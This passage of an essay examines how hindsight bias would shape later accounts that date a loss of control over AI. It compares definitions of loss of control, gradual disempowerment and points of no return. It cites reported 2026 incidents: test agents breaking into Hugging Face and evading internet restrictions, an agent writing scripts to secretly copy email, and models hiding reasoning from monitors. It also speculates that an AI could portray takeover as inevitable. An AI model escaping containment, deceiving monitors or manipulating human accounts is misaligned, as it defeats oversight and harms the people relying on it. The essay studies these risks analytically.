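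Notes on the reasons for a decision can fill some of these gaps. Wu and colleagues mention a small experiment, published by Davies in 1987, in which people wrote down their thoughts before learning an outcome. They showed less hindsight bias when they could reread these notes while recalling their judgment. This fits Fischhoff's hope, in his 2025 review, that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work where warnings have failed. Notes should do more than make people cautious, because they remind people of what once seemed important, including considerations that pointed to a different outcome.

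Notes also help to establish when a problem could have been recognized. If a nurse writes on 3 May that a patient has a fever, somebody could have noticed it by that date. If her notes do not mention a fever, that does not show she missed it, because she may have seen it and thought it unimportant. Notes can also be distorted by the expectation of hindsight. Wu and colleagues point out that people who expect others to second-guess them may take costly precautions. Such people may well also write their notes with a future inquiry in mind.

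### Reviewers who do not know the result

If nobody recorded a judgment at the time, an outcome-blind review can still provide one. Qualified people who don't know what happened are given only the evidence that was available on a given date. They play the same role as the uninformed group in a hindsight experiment. Blind and informed judgments can differ greatly, as they did in the drawbridge experiment and, by about the same margin, in Harvey's study of mammograms.

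Blind review can also produce a recognition date. Suppose a woman had mammograms in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and a court shows each one to 20 radiologists who know nothing about her. Two of the 20 would call her back for tests based on the first mammogram, seven based on the second, and 16 based on the third. If the standard is what most radiologists would have noticed, the recognition date is 2019. An expert witness who knows the diagnosis may find a shadow on the 2015 mammogram and honestly believe that it was visible all along.

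Organisers can partly fix two weaknesses in this procedure. People who know the outcome usually assemble the file, and they may include every document about the part that failed and few about anything else. An outsider who knows only the cut-off date could collect the documents instead. Reviewers may also guess that something went wrong, because people rarely review uneventful cases. Including cases that ended well would make this guess less reliable and show how often the supposed warning signs appear when no disaster follows.

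In court, the outcome is hard to hide from the people who decide. A negligence trial happens because someone was harmed, and jurors must hear about the harm to set damages. A separate panel could judge whether the defendant's precautions were reasonable without learning that they had failed. Hedden objects that the outcome is evidence and that jurors without it may judge less accurately. This objection applies to the question of how dangerous the situation was, but it has less force if the panel has to say only what a careful person would have concluded from a particular set of documents.

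Fischhoff's review lists patent evaluation among the practical tasks that hindsight affects. An invention deserves a patent only if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person beforehand, but the examiner judges this with the invention in front of him. One could give engineers the problem and the earlier publications, without the solution, and see how many arrive at the invention, but this would be expensive and would fail once the product was well known. American courts can instead use evidence from before the invention, such as others' failed attempts to solve the problem. The Supreme Court said in 1966 that such evidence might guard against hindsight.

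For famous events, there may be no experts who don't already know the outcome. Everyone who understands the politics of 1962 knows that the missile crisis ended in peace. Fischhoff could avoid this problem in his experiments by choosing an obscure war, but a historian of the missile crisis cannot.

### Language models as uninformed readers

A language model, a computer program that learns from large amounts of text, could in principle take the place of the missing expert, since its developers can choose what text it learns from. An ordinary model won't do, because if its training text includes later histories of the missile crisis, they can influence the probability it gives for a peaceful outcome as of 20 October 1962, even when it is asked for a forecast. Asking people to disregard the ending has done little to reduce their bias, and whether asking a model works better would have to be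 tested.

A model trained only on text from before the crisis would avoid this, provided the texts are dated correctly. A web page may keep its original date after someone edits it, and a reprinted book may have a new preface. Researchers could look for such leaks by asking the model about later events that nobody could have predicted, such as winning lottery numbers. They would also have to consider how the old texts survived. If archivists digitised the papers that later events had made famous, the model would learn from a collection selected with hindsight, even if every page was written before the crisis.

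## How later accounts might date a loss of control over AI

No study has tested how people would date a loss of control over AI. Psychologists have studied hindsight with wars, elections, blurred pictures and tumours, so any claim about later accounts of AI has to be extrapolated from those experiments. We can be fairly confident that people who know the outcome will judge it to have been more likely than people who don't, but much less confident about how many years earlier this would lead them to date the loss of control.

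### What would count as losing control

To date a loss of control over AI, a historian first has to know what the term means, but AI researchers use it for very different things. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date", and even a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules technically counts. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term much more narrowly, for cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had instead required "no clear path to regaining control".

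An invented case shows how much the wording of a definition can change the date. On 1 March, a company finds that it can no longer reliably shut down one of its models. By 10 March, copies are running in so many data centres that stopping them would mean switching off much of the internet for weeks. From 1 May, even that would not stop them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that wording, the company lost control on 1 March. Under the 2026 definition, it lost control by 10 March, when regaining control became extremely costly. Under the 2025 wording, it lost control on 1 May, if switching off the internet counts as a clear path to regaining control.

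The point of no return for a permanent loss is the end of April, since a shutdown would still have worked until then. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" to regain control as the critical one for planning an emergency response. It matters as much to a historian, because control lost in March may still be recoverable in April.

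People already disagree about whether "loss of control" describes events of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exam broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. That is a loss of control in a broad sense, but it does not meet the definition of Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost. A later writer who starts with the broad sense and ends with the narrow one could date a catastrophe to July 2026 without noticing the switch in meaning.

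There may also be no takeover for later accounts to date. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. For example, automated trading, pricing and delivery systems might interfere with one another so badly that no government could steer its economy, even though none of the systems was in charge.

### Sudden takeover and slow loss

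In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly outmanoeuvre people and institutions. Historians might argue about when it became unavoidable, but they would roughly agree on when it happened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no hostile plan or sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and states currently need people. About 60 per cent of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use those profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes both harder to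 use against them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

Many of the steps would look like successes. The economy might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve, while voters had less and less effect on what happened. A historian could choose from dozens of dates, such as the year in which labour's share of output fell below half, or the last election that changed a major policy. When hindsight raises the estimated probability of an outcome by a given amount, it also moves the inevitability date furthest if the process was slow. The recognition date, however, could actually be late, because prosperity would hide what was happening.

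Bengio and colleagues call loss through over-reliance on AI "passive" and confine their chapter on loss of control to "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine oversight. So when they stated in February 2026 that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", they were saying little about gradual loss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual loss the more likely kind.

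*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. Someone writing after a gradual loss of control would find this assumption hard to avoid, because they would know that progress had continued and might conclude that it could not have been stopped.

### Warnings and points of no return

Writers on AI risk discussed hindsight long before 2026. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argues that hindsight makes people greatly underestimate what it would have taken to prevent a disaster. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs about the seals, but to prevent the accident without hindsight, NASA would have had to act on every warning that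 looked equally serious. If there had been 40 such warnings and each had required a month's delay, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground for more than three years. The figure of 40 is invented, and Yudkowsky doesn't give a real one, so his example shows that people underestimate what prevention would have taken, but not by how much.

He adds that hindsight leads people to learn lessons that are too specific. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US authorities banned box-cutters from aircraft. If people lost control of AI because of a badly isolated test, and had the chance to learn from it, they might likewise make rules about isolating tests and neglect other ways of losing control.

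In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to the arrival of AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one three years later. People today can find signs that both inventions were near, but newspapers of the time show that people then either missed the signs or were very unsure what they meant. Yudkowsky expects the signs of advanced AI to be just as arguable.

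The examples of Wright and Fermi were chosen with hindsight. An estimate of how often experts miss a breakthrough two or three years away would also have to include the inventors who said "fifty years" and were right. Yudkowsky's weaker point still holds, because "fifty years" can feel equally true to an expert whether the breakthrough is near or decades away.

He also describes a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. This makes recognition hard to date, because many people may privately suspect that something is wrong well before anyone can say so without looking foolish, and a historian has to decide which of the two moments to date.

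Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could be years before AI systems hold any political power. In one of his examples, a company has a superhuman AI that is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Competitors will soon have their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The takeover might still take years, but it can no longer be prevented. He also raises the possibility that a gradual loss of influence began years ago.

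The date of Kokotajlo's point of no return depends on whose abilities one considers. A few hundred safety researchers may have run out of options while a government could still order every large data centre to close. His date can therefore be earlier than one based on what anyone could still do. Historians who use different definitions may disagree by years even if they agree on all the facts.

*AI Timelines and Points of No Return* proposes a "soft" point of no return, after which people could still switch the systems off but would lack the political will. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence is hardly a point of no return. In a year without political will, nobody can know whether it will come back. A historian who knows that it never did can date the soft point of no return to that year, and may forget that the date depends on what happened afterwards.

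### A thought experiment with four endings

Suppose researchers repeat the 1975 experiment with AI in place of the war in Nepal. They give 500 people a file of documents about AI up to the end of 2026. One hundred people read only the file. The other 400 are split into four equal groups, and each group also reads one sentence about what happened later, presented as true. One group reads that AI systems seized control in 2034, and another that people gradually lost their influence and by 2080 could not get it back. A third reads that governments brought AI under lasting control, and a fourth that AI stopped improving before the danger arose. Everyone then estimates how likely each of the four outcomes was at the end of 2026.

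If the 1975 result holds, each group told an ending will rate that ending as more likely than the group told no ending does, including the two groups that read about a good ending.

Suppose the uninformed group gives the seizure of control a 10 per cent chance. Multiplying the odds by 1.96, Fischhoff's average, would raise this to 18 per cent among those who read that it happened, and his highest multiplier, 3.5, would raise it to 28 per cent. Both estimates are far from certainty. To raise the estimate from 10 to 90 per cent, knowing the outcome would have to multiply the odds by 81.

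If the chance of a seizure started at 10 per cent and its odds doubled every year after 2026, a judge who did not know the outcome would see the chance reach 90 per cent in spring 2033, and one with the average hindsight bias would see it do so in spring 2032. For a slow loss that started at the same chance but whose odds grew by only a tenth each year, the date would move seven years, from 2073 to 2066. So a bias of the size Fischhoff found would not by itself lead people to say that the outcome was already settled in 2026. An account that said so would need something more, such as a broader definition, a strong wish to find a turning point, or good evidence that 2026 was decisive.

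All these numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows how people would judge an outcome that had overturned their own lives.

### Five facts from 2026

The endings would also change which facts people thought important. Five from 2026 can serve as examples:

- In February, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported the change.
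- From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- In late September, OpenAI paused training and some other work on its most capable models after its agents had got past restrictions.
- On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it.
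- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them.

The table gives plausible readings of each fact under three endings. They are guesses, since nobody has asked readers.

| Fact | Control lost years later | Control kept | No ending given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge | The industry gives up its brakes | A change of wording that did little harm | A weaker promise, effect unknown |
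| Hugging Face break-in | The first escape | The accident that taught companies to isolate their tests | A serious break-in that ended |
| OpenAI's pause | Too little and too late | The brakes worked | A stop by one company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI knew how dangerous its models were | OpenAI was careful | One model held back |
| Email scripts | An early case of secret plotting | Probably left out | Unused scripts, cause uncertain |

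If people lost control of AI, historians would emphasize the dropped pledge and the break-in. They would also cite the email scripts, perhaps without mentioning that the agent never ran them. If people kept control, historians would give more space to the pause and the shelved model, and might reduce the pledge to a footnote. The pause and the shelving are poor evidence for either ending because they fit both so easily, much as the caution of the British officers in Nepal seemed more important to readers who believed it had led to victory.

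None of the five facts shows that control has been lost or that people will keep it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and later investigated it. The company could still stop its training and withhold a model, and the scripts did nothing. But a company's ability to pause in 2026 is weak evidence that it could pause with more capable systems, or while its competitors carried on.

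The list is also a tiny selection. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents in the broad sense, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or roughly 340. A later historian would pick the few that resembled what eventually happened. If AI systems caused a financial collapse, he would quote Russell, who warned in November that such events could easily occur in financial markets. If the trouble came from faulty training, he might prefer an episode that few people would now count among the main events of 2026. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem* mentions in passing that Anthropic's researchers discarded three days of training for a model called Claude Mythos Preview in February after they found unwanted behaviour.

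### Who would write the account

Later writers would have reasons to prefer some dates for a loss of control to others. Much of the argument would be about whether anyone could have recognised the danger before the point of no return, because after that it would have been too late to act.

Developers would be in the position of the players who lost heavily in the stock market game and said they could not have seen it coming. If developers claimed that nobody could have known, they would be dating recognition of the danger after the point of no return, so that nobody was to blame. Documents from 2026 would make that claim hard to defend. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering, and people working at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that executives would put profit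 before safety. A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believed, since companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Developers might well find it easier to argue instead that they had warned everyone and that competition had left them no choice.

Critics who want to blame developers have to show that the danger was plain while there was still time to act, and they can cite documents from the time. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". No later memory can change what Coxon wrote, but a critic can quote him and leave out colleagues who expected to solve the technical problems. Russell has already asked when someone should have known that the agents in the July break-in had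 got out. The break-in began on 11 July and OpenAI noticed something on 19 July, but Hindustan Times found that nobody seemed to have an answer. If people can't agree on when a three-day break-in should have been recognised, they are unlikely to agree on the date for a loss of control that took thirty years.

Survivors who had no say in what happened might take comfort in thinking that nothing could have been done. Like disappointed voters, they would then see the loss as inevitable and date the point of no return earlier, perhaps to before they had heard of the problem. Survivors who wanted someone punished would side with the critics and need to date it later. The same person might give the earlier date in private and the later one in court.

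AI systems might also write the account. If control were lost slowly, this could happen without any plan, because AI might already produce most of what people read, including their history books. A model would tend to repeat the version of events in the documents it had learned from, whether those came from developers or their critics. After a takeover, a system with its own goals could have a practical reason to describe the change as inevitable, since people who believe they never had a chance are less likely to resist. This is speculation, and it assumes that such a system would still need people's cooperation.

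A writer who has something to gain from a particular date may still be right about it, whether that writer is a developer who says that nobody could have known or a critic who says that everybody could have. But a reader who knows what the writer has to gain can look for what the account leaves out, such as warnings in a developer's history or false alarms in a critic's.

### When an early date is right

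A strong objection to distrusting early dates is that the true point of no return may have been early and unnoticed. Kokotajlo's examples are of this kind, and in a slow loss the decisive step could be a law or a contract that hardly anyone discussed. People at the time would then have put the chance of disaster far too low, and the early date in a later account would be a correction. Someone who always moved dates later to allow for hindsight bias would repeat the original mistake.

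Hindsight bias would tend to make people date a loss of control over AI early, whether or not it happened early. An early date in a later account is therefore weak evidence of when control was lost, though it may still be correct.

Suppose there are 100 possible histories in which people lose control over AI, and the point of no return comes before the end of 2026 in 20 of them. Survivors date it that early in 16 of those 20, but also in 48 of the other 80. Their early dates are therefore right in 16 of 64 histories, so hearing one raises the chance of an early point of no return only from 20 to 25 per cent. Now suppose that reviewers who see only documents from before 2027, without knowing the ending, judge that it was already too late in 12 of the 20 early cases and 12 of the 80 late ones. That judgement is right half the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters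 how often a source would give an early date by mistake.

Survivors may also know things that such reviewers don't. If investigators opened a company's files in 2040 and found that a model had secretly copied itself to outside servers in 2026, that would be a new fact about 2026 and a good reason for an earlier date. If an account only gives more weight to facts that everyone knew in 2026, the new weighting may be right, but knowing the outcome tends to make people weigh those facts more heavily.

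Learning that people lost control should also change some views of how likely it was. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion varies greatly and that some experts consider such scenarios implausible. Someone who in 2026 thought the chance was equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent would have forecast 10 per cent. After a loss of control, she should say 20, because the outcome has ruled out zero. This rise is slightly larger than the average bias would produce from the same starting point. It is entirely justified as an estimate of how likely the loss was, but a 20 per cent chance is far from showing that the loss was already inevitable.

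The best way to test a claim about a point of no return is to ask whether actions still available after that point could have prevented the outcome. Anyone who places the point before September 2026 has to explain why OpenAI's pause, or a longer one that included other companies, could not have done so. A good explanation might be that competitors would have refused to join. The claim would then depend on evidence about those competitors, which historians can look for, rather than on how inevitable the outcome feels.

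### Records people could make now

Several people who work on AI recorded their expectations for it in 2026. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that agents working as a swarm might be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies put more time into safeguards. He spoke on 12 September, so that means between March and September 2027. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, warned that decisions over the next year could determine whether people keep control.

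These dated statements would make a poor baseline. Amodei gave no probability and attached a condition, so if no swarm appears, he can say either that the safeguards worked or that he said only "might". Wang's warning has no probability either. Hubinger gave a number, but "more than 10 per cent" could mean 11 or 60, and people could lose control without dying out. All three work for companies that build AI, and their views may differ from other experts' views.

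A more useful forecast would describe the event exactly. A forecaster might give the chance that, by the end of 2030, some AI system will keep running for 30 days while its developer and at least one government try to stop it. She would update the figure every three months and note her reasons. She could also say which actions would still prevent such an event, and the deadline for each. Few forecasters are asked when the last of these deadlines, the point of no return, would fall, although people would later dispute that date most.

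Even when a question is exact, its wording can change the forecast. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2017). Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people collectively put an even chance at 121 years away, while those asked about every task put it at 44. A historian who found only one of these answers would badly misjudge what the field expected. Forecasts of a slow loss of control are also hard to check, because no single event would settle them.

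Thresholds that people fix in advance can also help. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has published a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm. If an independent body published its assessment of the level every month, historians could see when observers thought the situation had got worse, without relying on their memories. Many companies have their own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models.

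But most of the frameworks are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own, as Anthropic did in February. A historian who found only the latest version would not know what the company had once promised, so libraries should keep every version with its date. Bengio and colleagues also warn that capabilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has crossed a threshold, even one that everyone has agreed on.

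Company thresholds are also of little use for tracking a slow loss of control, which can happen without any single model being dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of widely read or watched material that people create. They admit that such measures often lack an outside standard. Even so, yearly figures from 2026 onwards would let a historian see how fast human influence had been changing, which is important for dating a slow process.

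Companies could write incident reports that record who knew what and when. For the July break-in, the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's first suspicion are public. The cause of the September pause is already less clear. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) connected it with agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. Such differences are easy to resolve within weeks, but resolving them after twenty years is very hard.

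A good incident report also records uncertainty. When OpenAI disclosed the email scripts, it said the behaviour might come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but that it was not sure. If the cause turns out to be something else, the disclosure will show that the company did not know it in November 2026.

But companies write most of these reports about themselves and can leave out what embarrasses them. The systems' own records may also mislead. HotNews.ro reports that some unreleased models are getting better at hiding their reasoning or producing explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. A log could then show what a model wrote and did, but not reliably why.

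The count of incidents also doesn't show why the rate rose to 11.3 a day. Agents may have become harder to control, more people may have used them, or more people may have reported what they saw. To tell these apart, a historian would need to know how many agents were running and how many tests ended without trouble, but companies have little reason to publish uneventful tests.
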